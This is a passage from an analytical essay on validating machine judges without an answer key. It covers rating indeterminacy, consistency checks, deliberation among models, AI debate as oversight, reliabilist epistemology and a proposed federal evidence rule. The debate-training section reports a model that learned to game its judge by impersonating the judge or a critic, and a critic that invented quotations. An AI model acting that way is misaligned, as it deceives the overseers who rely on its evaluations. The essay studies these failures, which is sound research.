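Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, propose letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable. They prove that when raters must pick only one, their choices can't reveal which answers they would have selected, unless the task provides an option such as "maybe" for items with more than one reasonable answer. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine models, choosing a model by the usual measures of agreement sometimes led to one that performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen by their method.

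The size of that improvement is uncertain because the existing data contained only the human raters' forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often raters would also have accepted the other answer, and they tried a range of assumptions. When they assumed this was rare, one of the forced-choice measures did almost as well as theirs.

Courts could use the same idea to estimate how many of their cases are indeterminate, a number that Hasday's test for consensus requires. If most judges who read a file said that either verdict was defensible, it would make little sense to count a machine's choice between them as a mistake.

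### Answers that cannot all be right

A less ambitious approach is to look for mistakes without estimating accuracy. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, use rules that the correct answers to related questions must satisfy, even when nobody knows those answers. For example, if a defendant should get bail, so should an otherwise identical defendant with a shorter criminal record. A machine that breaks this rule has decided at least one of the two cases wrongly, although the check doesn't show which.

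The researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, the records of 1,560 defendants, along with altered versions that were clearly better or worse. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model refused bail to the original defendant but granted it to a version with a worse record.

A failed check proves that a machine made a mistake, but not that a person would make fewer. Leela Chess Zero plays chess far better than any human, yet it fails such checks. When researchers rotated or mirrored the board in positions where this doesn't affect the game, the program's estimate of a player's winning chances sometimes changed by as much as 69%. Such large changes were very rare in random positions, but a search designed to provoke failures found up to nine times as many.

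Passing the checks proves even less, because a machine can be consistently wrong. Improving one kind of consistency can also leave others no better or make them worse. A forecaster's probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 100%, but GPT-4's were far off for 10.9% of questions. Telling it to consider both questions together reduced this to 2.9%, but the share of questions on which rewording greatly changed the forecast rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

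Disagreement between judges also sets a minimum number of mistakes, as it did in the Kansas experiment. If each case has two possible verdicts and two judges disagree in 30 of 100 cases, they have made at least 30 mistakes between them, so they can't both be right 90% of the time. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses similar reasoning to show when at least one of two graders must have fallen below a chosen standard.

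Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* that complete agreement doesn't rule out any error rate. If the two judges agree in all 100 cases, they could both be right in all of them, none of them, or any number in between.

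## Does deliberation among machine judges improve verdicts?

Condorcet's theorem works best when judges reach their verdicts separately. But appeal judges usually discuss a case before they decide it, and one may catch a mistake the others would have made. Hasday therefore proposes a second process for machine judges, in which simulated appeal judges argue and bargain with one another.

Hasday thinks copying the majority works less well for appeals than for motions to dismiss. US federal appeals courts usually hear cases in panels of three, and two judges who win a panel vote may be in the minority on the full court. When the full court sits together, its members are less likely to decide independently. An appeal also produces a written opinion that later courts must follow. That opinion can fall anywhere between very liberal and very conservative, but Condorcet's original theorem covers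 only a choice between two answers.

### A court of robot justices

Hasday imagines nine robot justices, each a replica of one member of the US Supreme Court. They would hear cases in panels of three, each with two replicas of Republican appointees and one of a Democratic appointee, to match the Court's six-to-three split. Two votes would decide a case, but the robot justices would earn a reward for unanimity. The human justices would still hear some cases to keep the replicas' data up to date, and might also review the replicas' decisions. Hasday admits that this is science fiction for now.

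Hasday gives two reasons for mixing ideologies. Judges who share an outlook tend to follow one another instead of thinking for themselves, so they make the same mistakes. A judge from the other side can also expose colleagues who ignore a precedent. He cites research by Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller, who found that appeals panels with judges from both parties were more likely to follow precedent. Following precedent counts as accuracy in an appeals court, which is bound by it, but matters less for a replica of the Supreme Court, which can overrule its own decisions.

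He prefers small panels because members of a large one can leave the hard work to others. This is a good reason to keep panels of human judges small, but it hardly applies to machines, because a program has no workload to avoid.

Human judges already have a reason to compromise, since a dissent means extra writing for both sides. For the robot justices, Hasday suggests a points game. Each would score more points the closer the opinion came to its own view, with more at stake in cases that matter more to the justice it copies. Each would also get a bonus if the panel was unanimous, which is supposed to encourage compromise.

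### Dissent and compromise in real courts

Hasday's model is the federal appeals courts, where judges dissented in only 2.6% of cases between 1990 and 2007, compared with 62% in the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court has nine judges rather than the usual three, but this explains little of the gap. If judges dissented independently and at the same rate as appeals judges, a court of nine would have a dissent in about 7.6% of cases (1 − 0.974³). However, the Supreme Court chooses unusually hard cases, while appeals courts must also hear routine ones, so the gap probably exaggerates how much appeals judges compromise.

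Studies of mixed panels provide more direct evidence. Panels with two Republican appointees and one Democratic appointee decide less conservatively than all-Republican panels, and panels with two Democratic appointees and one Republican appointee decide less liberally than all-Democratic panels. Hasday argues that if only the middle judge's view mattered, having one judge from the other party should make no significant difference.

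Mixed panels would be somewhat more moderate even if nobody compromised. Suppose judges are placed on a scale from 1 for the most liberal to 10 for the most conservative, and Republican appointees are spread evenly between 6 and 9. On an all-Republican panel, the middle judge is at 7.5 on average. On a mixed panel, the middle judge is the less conservative of the two Republican appointees, who is at 7 on average. Hasday also cites better evidence of compromise. Lee Epstein and colleagues found that individual judges vote more moderately when a judge appointed by the other party sits with them.

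### Is the average view the most accurate?

In Hasday's example, three judges are at 8, 7 and 3, for an average of 6. If the middle judge controls the opinion, it will be at 7. A strict unanimity rule would give the judge at 3 as much bargaining power as the other two together, so Hasday would expect an opinion halfway between the two sides, or about 5.25. He thinks milder pressure to agree would produce an opinion near 6, because the majority would make some concessions but could go ahead alone if the third judge demanded too much.

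He considers the average the most accurate position because it best represents the judges' views, and so the fewest judges will call it wrong. But the most representative position depends on how we measure distance. An opinion at 7 is 5 steps in total from the three judges' views (1 + 0 + 4), while the average, 6, is 6 steps away (2 + 1 + 3). The average does better only if we square the distances, which gives 14 for an opinion at 6 and 17 for one at 7. The average also doesn't necessarily have the fewest critics, since none of the three judges thinks 6 is right.

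If the legal question has a right answer, the average of 6 is closer to it than the middle judge's 7 only when that answer is below 6.5. The earlier algebra of squared errors guarantees that the average does at least as well as a randomly chosen panel member, but not that it does as well as the middle judge. The average also changes with appointments. If the judge at 3 retires and a president appoints one at 9, the average rises from 6 to 8, even though the law has not changed.

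Hasday makes an exception when a judge has extreme views, and thinks the middle view is more accurate in that case. But the judge at 3 is already four steps from the nearest colleague, and it is hard to say whether that is extreme without some idea of the right answer.

The points game might not produce the average either. Suppose each robot justice loses a point for every step between the opinion and its own view, and each gains one point if the panel is unanimous. The justices at 8 and 7 would do as well with a unanimous opinion at 6 as with a split decision at 7. But all three would do better if the decision at 7 were unanimous, so the justice at 3 has little bargaining power. The programmers could adjust the bonus until the opinions came out near the average, but if they want the average, they could just calculate it. Deliberation can make the verdict more accurate only if it brings out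 something that at least one judge had missed.

### Discussion or a simple vote?

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested whether discussion improves language models' answers. Five copies of a model answered questions separately, then read one another's answers and reconsidered over two, three or five rounds. They compared the final majority answer with a simple vote on the first answers. The table shows average accuracy over seven tests, including arithmetic, medicine and formal logic.

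| Model | One copy alone | Best form of discussion | Simple vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Voting's lead over discussion with Qwen comes from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and discussion 76%. On the other six tests, discussion averaged 73.4% and voting 73.2%. With Llama, voting led by about two points even with arithmetic excluded. Discussion therefore added little or nothing to a vote, although it took more computing.

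Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose a model's belief is an urn with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60% of the time. It receives an answer from another copy with the same urn and adds a matching ball. With probability 0.6 that answer is right, and the model's chance of being right rises to 4/6. With probability 0.4 it is wrong, and the chance falls to 3/6. The average is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6, the same as before. Discussion makes some models more likely to be right and others less likely, but it doesn't improve their accuracy on average.

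This explanation assumes that a wrong answer is as persuasive as a right one. If right answers usually come with better reasons, discussion can help. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the result with a proof by Hu and colleagues that discussion beats a majority vote under certain conditions. To estimate the room for improvement, Choi and colleagues prevented any copy that had found the right answer from changing it, and accuracy in formal logic after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%. But they needed the answer key to know which answers to protect. When they favoured the majority's answers instead, Qwen's overall accuracy reached about 76%, slightly below that of the simple vote.

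Deliberation works better when the models differ. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, put small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into a chat room and asked them to reach a consensus. When the models estimated the number of disks in a jar, their consensus had a squared error of 0.164 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.195 for the average of the three models' first estimates. Letting the models see one another's numbers without talking helped less, so the conversation itself seems to have been useful.

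Discussion also beat averaging when the models looked for sabotage in records of another AI's work, and when they forecast the 2026 football World Cup, where the discussing groups did better than the independent ones on 31 of 44 events. In a fourth task, reviewing scientific papers, discussion moved the models' ratings closer to the human reviewers' decisions, which might have been wrong.

Discussion among three copies of the same model didn't help in the two tasks where the researchers tried it. This fits the results of Choi and colleagues, who mostly used copies. On three of the four tasks, however, the best single model beat the mixed group. Google's model was best at the jar and football tasks but worst at detecting sabotage. A court without an answer key couldn't tell which model to trust, so a mixed group might still be its best choice.

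Other recent comparisons are less encouraging. *HCP-MAD* (2026) reports 54.0% accuracy on difficult science questions for its debate system and 52.5% for a simple vote. Those percentages fit a test of 198 questions, which would make the difference three answers. In *DeliberationBench*, Kaushal and Singh (2026) compared three forms of deliberation with choosing the best response from a pool. The chosen response had a win rate of 82.5%, against 13.8% for the best form of deliberation. But choosing requires someone or something that can recognise the best response, and that ability is in doubt when courts compare judges.

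### What happens when judges must agree

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested a setup closer to Hasday's panel. They instructed model judges to start with either a correct or a mistaken belief about a topic, such as whether supersonic passenger aircraft ever existed. Each judge read a debate between two stronger models and then chose between two statements. Some panels voted immediately, while others discussed the question first.

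Requiring a consensus made panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate. Their accuracy fell from 49% to 44% during the discussion, while panels that voted after the debate reached 54%. These figures are close to 50% because half of the panels had a majority that held the mistaken belief. Accuracy fell even in panels that began with a correct majority, from 93% to 82%. Judges in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time when the panel had to agree, compared with 25% when it didn't.

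Judges sometimes gave up correct answers during discussion. In panels of three copies of the same model without a consensus rule, minority judges whose instructions favoured the correct answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while those whose instructions favoured the wrong answer switched to the correct one only 18% of the time. In panels of seven judges from different models, minority judges abandoned the correct answer 11% of the time and switched to it 28% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%.

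This supports Hasday's preference for diverse panels but not his pressure towards unanimity. His version is milder than the experiment's, because the majority can still rule without the other judges' agreement. He also wants judges to compromise on how far an opinion goes, whereas the judges in this experiment had only two options. But judges must also decide who wins an appeal, and they can't compromise on that. Increasing the panels from three judges to seven made no reliable difference, so small panels seem to lose little.

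The members of the mixed panels differed in both their models and the personal backgrounds the researchers assigned them, so it is unclear which difference helped. Neither was the ideological difference that Hasday wants, and choosing models from several companies may not provide much of it. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) placed 15 Supreme Court justices and 32 language models on one scale, according to how they decided cases, and found that the models were closer together than the justices.

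Hasday would instead copy individual justices, and researchers have begun to imitate parts of the justices' work. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) gives a model the facts of a case and the transcript of the oral argument so far, then asks it to predict a named justice's next question. Imitating how the justices bargain will be harder, because they deliberate in private and leave no transcript.

### Debate before a weaker judge

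Courts also have lawyers argue to persuade a judge rather than each other. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a similar debate between AI models to help people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two equally capable models defend opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right.

The proposal rests on the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose a judge has no time to read a 1,000-page record, and one debater falsely claims that it never mentions a payment. The other debater only has to point to the page that does. A broader claim may need several rounds, in which the debaters break it into smaller claims and pursue the one they disagree about. If each round halves the disputed part of the record, ten rounds reduce 1,000 pages to one that the judge can read.

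A dishonest debater can try to make an argument so complicated that nobody can find the flaw. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, describe how theorists have responded. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed debates in which an honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computing, and a dishonest one gains nothing from having vastly more. Their 2025 version, prover-estimator debate, aims to reduce the threat from persuasive arguments that are hard to check. One debater breaks a claim into parts, and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true, instead of having to find the exact flaw. Also in 2025, Marie Buhl and colleagues sketched a case for the safety of AI systems trained by debate. Their case depends on the judge's verdicts being good enough to train on, and on further assumptions about how the training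 goes.

An early experiment by the research organisation Ought shows why breaking an argument into steps isn't enough. People judged claims about film reviews they hadn't read, and each person saw only one step of the supporting argument. A claim passed only if the judges accepted every step. Accuracy on 49 claims was 55% without an argument and 69% with the longest arguments, but the researchers chose the passing marks after seeing the results, and other marks lowered the 69% to as little as 55%. The judges also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Long arguments make such errors likely, because judges who accept each sound step 90% of the time accept all four steps of a sound argument only 66% of the time.

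In a 2024 experiment, Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a text that the judge couldn't read, and debate helped both human and model judges. In another experiment that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues let the judges see everything the debaters saw, and found little benefit over having the judges answer alone. This suggests that much of debate's early success came from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked, rather than from better reasoning about shared evidence.

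Elasky and colleagues tested when debate helps with shared evidence. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In the other two, it made no difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument produced no measurable improvement.

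In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, human judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after they read a debate, which is only a little better than a coin toss. Those who heard from a single adviser did not improve. The starting point was low because the researchers had chosen about half of the participants for their mistaken beliefs. Among model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although the fall could be due to chance.

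### When the debaters learn to win

A debater with a lot of practice may learn to persuade the judge rather than find the truth. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker model acting as judge accepted its solution. Without an opponent, the model learned to trick the judge. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions included comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge accepted more and more solutions while fewer of them were correct.

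The researchers then added a critic, which earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers used the true answers for training. Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling, which matters more because nobody would know when to stop training without an answer key.

The critic also learned tricks. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited it to 50–150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations, which the judge often accepted. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, although the solver also began using capital letters and accusations.

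### From questions with answers to questions without

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the answers to the questions or, in the case of the football forecasts, soon learned them. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether the benefits of debate carry over to subjects where nobody can verify the answers. They warn that a judge may find it much harder there to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one. Elasky and colleagues likewise describe the extension to such subjects as a hypothesis.

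To rely on these results, a court would have to assume that its judges can check the decisive points about as often as the judges in the experiments could. Suppose a judge is 60% accurate without debate, and that debate raises her accuracy to 75% when she can check the decisive point but lowers it to 45% when she has to rely on how convincing the debaters sound. If she can check that point in 80% of the test questions, debate raises her overall accuracy to 69%. If she can check it in only 40% of real cases, debate lowers her accuracy to 57%. She can look up whether a complaint alleges a particular fact when deciding a motion to dismiss, but she can't look up whether a witness is lying or whether the purpose of a statute should outweigh its wording.

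The court would also have to assume that settings chosen on one kind of question suit another. Kenton and colleagues could see that their word limit worked because they knew the right answers. A limit that stops a critic from overwhelming the judge in mathematics might stop a lawyer from explaining a subtle point of law, and the court couldn't check whether it had.

Finally, debate can only reveal what at least one debater knows or can find. The debaters in Khan's experiments had the text that contained the answer, but in a criminal trial the whole record may support the wrong verdict. If Dietrich's innocent man insists on his false confession and no other evidence contradicts it, a debater arguing for his innocence has nothing decisive to show the judge.

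## What standard of justification must an argument from process meet?

Majority voting, consistency and debate can make verdicts more accurate under the right conditions, but nobody can confirm that those conditions hold by checking the verdicts. Anyone who trusts a machine on these grounds is trusting the process that produced its verdicts. Philosophers have long disagreed about when such trust is justified.

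Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) gives the most influential account, which holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A process is reliable if it tends "to produce beliefs that are true rather than false" (quoted in Schmidt and Blatt, *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, 2026). Ordinary eyesight and memory meet this standard, while guesswork and wishful thinking don't. A child who sees a dog in the garden is justified in believing it is there, even if she doesn't know how eyesight works.

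According to reliabilism, a reliable process can justify a belief even if nobody understands the process. This seems to suit machine judges, but even if a machine is reliable, its advocate has to give a court reasons to think so.

### One verdict, many processes

The process behind any verdict belongs to several types at once. When a machine rules on an oral contract, the process is an instance of "this model deciding a dispute", "this model deciding a contract dispute" and "this model deciding a dispute about an oral contract". Each type has its own reliability, and Goldman's definition doesn't specify which one determines whether the verdict is justified. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed this objection, known as the generality problem, in 1998.

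Suppose an arbitration service tests a machine and its human arbitrators on 1,000 old disputes in which documents found later revealed the right answer.

| Type of dispute | Number | Machine right | Arbitrators right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All disputes | 1,000 | 88% | 85% |
| Contracts | 200 | 80% | 85% |
| Oral contracts | 50 | 92% | 80% |

The machine is the better decider in a new dispute about an oral contract according to the first and third rows, but the worse one according to the second. An advocate who can choose the row can therefore win the argument for either side.

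Choosing the narrowest type doesn't help, because it contains only the new dispute, in which the machine's success rate is either 0% or 100% and nobody knows which. Narrow types also leave few cases for testing. In the last row, the machine was right 46 times and the arbitrators 40 times, a gap that could be due to chance. Dietrich's objection to the jury theorem is closely related, since a judge's competence in one trial can differ greatly from her competence over all criminal trials.

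In 2004 James Beebe proposed dividing a type of process into smaller types until no further division would change the reliability. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson replied in 2013 that one can always separate the cases the process got right from those it got wrong, so the dividing stops only when reliability reaches 0% or 100%. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) quotes Stefan Buijsman's conclusion that a claim of reliability needs a method for choosing the range of cases.

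A court choosing a procedure can sort cases into categories that a clerk can recognise beforehand, and send each category to whichever decider is more accurate there. In the example, the arbitrators would keep the written contracts and the machine would take everything else. The arbitrators were right in 130 of the 150 written-contract disputes, and the machine in 114. Together they would get 896 of the 1,000 disputes right, more than either alone. But the service can sort disputes this way only because it had the correct answers to past ones. A court without such answers doesn't know which categories to separate, and no clerk could pick out the misleading cases.

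### Computations that nobody can follow

A mathematician can justify every step of a proof. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, pointed out that nobody can do this for a large computation. At one step per second, checking a billion steps would take almost 32 years. Humphreys called a process "epistemically opaque" to someone who doesn't know all the steps that matter to its result. In 2004 he concluded that computational science must stop insisting on transparency, though he left open what should replace it.

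In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a replacement called computational reliabilism. In the version Durán develops in *Beyond transparency* (2025), we are justified in believing a program's output if the program is reliable, and we judge its reliability from evidence outside its inner workings. He calls this evidence "reliability indicators" and describes three kinds. Technical indicators include error rates, validation against real data and sound programming practice. Scientific indicators concern whether the program properly uses the concepts, theories and expertise of its field. Social indicators include replication, debate, and acceptance or rejection by the communities concerned. No indicator guarantees reliability, and Durán gives no rule for weighing them when they conflict.

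He argues that transparency is unnecessary, and uses a notorious program to show that transparency can also mislead. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a program on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 out of 1 on the scale researchers use to grade pretrial risk tools. When they assigned the labels at random, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had evidently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

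An explanation of the program might trace its answer to the distance between a man's eyes. Durán replies that this shows how the program reached its answer but gives no reason to believe that the man is a criminal. Justifying the answer by the same calculations that produced it would be circular. He considers the program unreliable because it has no connection to what researchers know about the causes of crime.

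Although an explanation can't justify a verdict by itself, it can expose a bad one. In another experiment Durán mentions, a program that classified pictures of huskies and wolves turned out to be relying on snow in the background. Learning that a machine judge was relying on a defendant's postcode would be just as useful. Durán's own objection to the face program also depends on knowing that it used only faces.

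The generality problem also affects Durán's indicators. He describes IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, as only locally reliable. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. The mismatch shows that a record from one country is weak support for using a program in another, though it doesn't prove that Watson was wrong, since the doctors might have been.

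### Rare but serious mistakes

Humphreys later objected to reliabilism itself. Suppose a face-recognition program has an excellent record, then makes one outrageous misidentification. Its error rate hardly changes, yet Humphreys thought we should stop treating it as a source of knowledge. He argued that we have to weigh how often a system succeeds against how severe its errors are.

Durán's answer depends on what caused the error. Some errors are random faults, which are not evidence of how reliable the program is in general. To check whether an error is random, he suggests running the program again under similar conditions. If a random fault corrupts one run in 1,000, it will corrupt both of two independent runs only once in a million, so an error that recurs is almost certainly systematic.

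For systematic errors, Durán looks for the indicator that failed. If a program can't recognise people in surgical masks, we should suspend our trust until the masks come off or someone improves the program. If the indicator was wrong from the start, as with the face program's high score, we should replace it with a better one. Sometimes an indicator is missing, as when the drug-monitoring system NarxCare wrongly flagged a patient as a drug abuser because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. Durán would leave such cases to the doctors and researchers concerned, whose debate could override the other indicators.

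He also suspects that Humphreys expects more certainty than any theory of knowledge can offer. This is a fair reply about accuracy. If a machine errs in 20 of 1,000 cases and a judge in 30, the machine is more accurate even if its worst mistake is far worse than any of the judge's.

A bizarre mistake can still be important evidence about accuracy. If a machine convicts a man of a robbery that took place while he was in prison, it may also be ignoring alibis in cases where nobody has noticed. A court can recognise such an error without an answer key, because any competent judge would reject the verdict. But Durán's remedies all begin with someone recognising the error, which he assumes the relevant community can do. If a machine convicts an innocent man who has falsely confessed, nobody will think to run the program again.

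### Who relies on the result, and for what

Schmidt and Blatt accept much of computational reliabilism but think it treats the program too much in isolation. People form beliefs by reading a program's output, so the process includes the reader. Their example is a rescue robot that searches buildings for radioactive material and labels what its camera detects. If the screen shows "door, 100%", a developer who knows the robot's weaknesses may still have doubts, while an inexperienced police officer may feel certain. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another. Similarly, a risk score may help a judge who knows its error rate and mislead one who takes it as a fact about the defendant.

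They also argue that the standard for calling a process reliable should rise with the moral stakes. Suppose you remember that your bank opens on Saturdays, and so put off depositing a cheque. Your memory may be good enough if a late deposit would cost you a small fine, but you ought to check the opening hours if it would be disastrous.

This is sensible advice for deciding whether to rely on a single source, but it applies differently to a choice between two judges. Suppose the evidence makes it 90% likely that a machine would make 20 fewer mistakes per 1,000 cases than human judges, and 10% likely that it would make 100 more. On average, switching to the machine would prevent 0.9 × 20 = 18 mistakes and add 0.1 × 100 = 10, for a net reduction of 8. That figure is the same whether each mistake means a small fine or ten years in prison. Higher stakes make it worse both to adopt a bad machine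 and to reject a good one, so they clearly justify investigating the machine further before deciding.

Most people can't assess a complex program themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt would rely on independent certifiers. These institutions would need to know the program's main components, its design choices and the problems its developers expect. Schmidt and Blatt therefore doubt that computational reliabilism can avoid the demand for transparency altogether.

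### Which indicators survive without answers?

Durán's best examples come from fields where people can eventually see the results. The program BenevolentAI identified an arthritis drug, baricitinib, as a possible treatment for Covid-19, and doctors could see whether their patients improved. The radiotherapy machine Therac-25 gave patients overdoses of radiation, and such failures changed how people write software. Durán expects good methods to outlast bad ones because people can see the good ones succeed.

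Courts have much less protection against bad methods. Some courts in medieval Europe tested defendants by making them carry a hot iron and inspecting the burn a few days later. The procedure had set rules, specialists to administer it and wide public acceptance, and it lasted for centuries. Nobody had a dependable way to count the innocent people it condemned.

Some indicators remain useful when nobody can check the verdicts. Programmers can test whether the software follows its specification, and lawyers can check whether it applies the right statute. Experimenters can reword a case file and see whether the verdict changes. Certifiers can look for obvious mistakes in cases with a clear right answer. All these checks are better at revealing that a machine is poor than at confirming that it is good.

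How strongly passing a check supports a machine's accuracy depends on how often poor machines pass it too. Suppose half of all machines are more accurate than human judges. All of these pass an inspection, as do 40% of the others. A machine that passes then has a 71% chance of being more accurate than the judges (50 out of 70). If a second inspection catches different faults and also passes all the good machines but only 40% of the remaining poor ones, the chance rises to 86% (50 out of 58). If it catches only the same faults as the first, the chance stays at 71%. But to measure the 40% pass rate, someone must already have identified some poor machines by other means.

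### Marking one's own work

A machine can't show that it is accurate by grading itself. It would agree with all its own verdicts and get a perfect score, however accurate it really was.

A machine's verdicts cannot be used to grade its rivals, as baseball's cameras are used to grade umpires, unless someone has first shown that the machine is more accurate. Suppose a judge is right in 90% of cases with two possible verdicts, and a machine is right in 70%. If their errors are unrelated, they agree in 66% of cases. Using the machine's verdicts as the answer key would therefore give the machine a score of 100% and the judge 66%, while using the judge's verdicts would reverse the scores.

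The philosopher William Alston called an argument "epistemically circular" if it relies on a source of belief to show that the source is reliable. People who test their eyesight by looking again argue this way. Alston saw that a fortune-teller could do the same by using her crystal ball to confirm its earlier readings. He thought we can't escape this circularity for perception as a whole, but that it is still reasonable to trust our senses because we have no real alternative to them and they help us predict and control events. The first reason doesn't apply to a machine judge, because courts already have human judges.

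The sociologist Harry Collins found a similar circle in physics. Around 1970 Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, but other physicists built detectors and found nothing. They had to know whether there were waves to detect before they could tell whether their detectors worked, but they needed a working detector to find out. Collins called this the experimenters' regress and argued that the data alone could not end it.

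The philosopher Allan Franklin disagreed, partly because critics had found faults in Weber's analysis that anyone could recognise. Weber had reported simultaneous signals in his detector and another laboratory's, but the laboratories' clocks were set to different time standards, so the signals had actually arrived hours apart. Physicists could reject this result without knowing whether the waves existed, just as a court can reject a verdict that contradicts itself without knowing whether the defendant is guilty.

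### How thermometers improved

The best reply to the regress comes from the history of temperature. Nobody could check the first thermometers against one known to be accurate, because none existed. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how scientists improved them anyway.

Scientists began with the sensations of hot and cold. They placed some trust in early instruments because the readings usually rose when things felt hotter. They could then use the instruments to correct the sensations. If you put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermometer gives one reading, and it is easy to accept that the sensations are wrong because they conflict. Scientists then looked for events that always happen at the same temperature, such as the melting of ice, and used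 them to mark a scale. Chang calls this process "epistemic iteration". Each stage starts from an imperfect standard and produces a better one, which can then correct the first.

Mercury and alcohol thermometers marked at the same two points could still disagree in between. In the 1840s the French scientist Victor Regnault responded by testing whether thermometers of the same type always agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much more closely. He could therefore prefer air thermometers without assuming that he knew the true temperature.

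A court could similarly start by testing a machine on determinate cases, where the correct verdict is clear. If the machine did well, the court could use it to look for human mistakes by asking judges to reconsider cases where it disagreed with them, without telling them which verdict was the machine's. Suppose the machine flags a filing deadline that a judge overlooked, and the judge agrees after rereading the file. The court would then have some reason to trust the machine without having used its verdicts to grade the judges.

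The comparison is weakest in hard cases, which are like the middle of a thermometer's scale. A machine and a judge may agree on every determinate case and still disagree on the rest. Regnault's test would rule out a machine whose verdicts changed with the wording of the file, but several consistent machines could pass it and still disagree. Scientists could also connect temperature to many other measurable quantities, such as the pressure of a gas. Guilt has far fewer such connections, though DNA and recovered documents sometimes provide one.

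### Judging the method instead of the conclusion

When US judges decide which expert witnesses a jury may hear, they have to assess methods whose conclusions they can't check. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two children and their parents claimed that a drug for morning sickness had caused the children's birth defects. The Supreme Court told trial judges to focus on an expert's method, not the conclusion, so a judge doesn't need to know whether the drug causes birth defects. The judge should consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it.

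The Court softened the distinction in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), conceding that "conclusions and methodology are not entirely distinct from one another". A judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between it and the data is too large. This fits the robbery example, in which an absurd conclusion was a reason to doubt the method.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now sets the standard for expert testimony, including testimony that relies on AI. The standard is less clear when nobody testifies as an expert. Judge Jesse Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) gives the example of a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a face-recognition system and has no idea how it works. In August 2025 Furman's committee published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. It would have applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without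 an expert. The evidence would have had to help the jury or judge, rest on sufficient data, and come from reliable methods reliably applied. The proposal exempted simple instruments such as thermometers and scales, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, pointed out that the term, read literally, could cover a computer printout. Proskauer reports that the American Association for Justice worried about location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* describes a narrower phrase from the law professor Andrea Roth, "computer-generated conclusions".

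Commenters also disagreed about whether the rule would keep bad evidence out or let it in. The foundation argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. NACDL (2026), a comment from criminal defence lawyers, cites another group's description of the rule as a "pathway for admission". Roth replied that courts can already admit AI evidence without an expert. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule because AI output often works like expert testimony, according to its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*.

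Others doubted that the problem existed yet. The Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered such evidence. One witness told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) that a search of case law up to January 2026 had found no attempt to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that AI evidence without experts was already a problem, especially in criminal cases.

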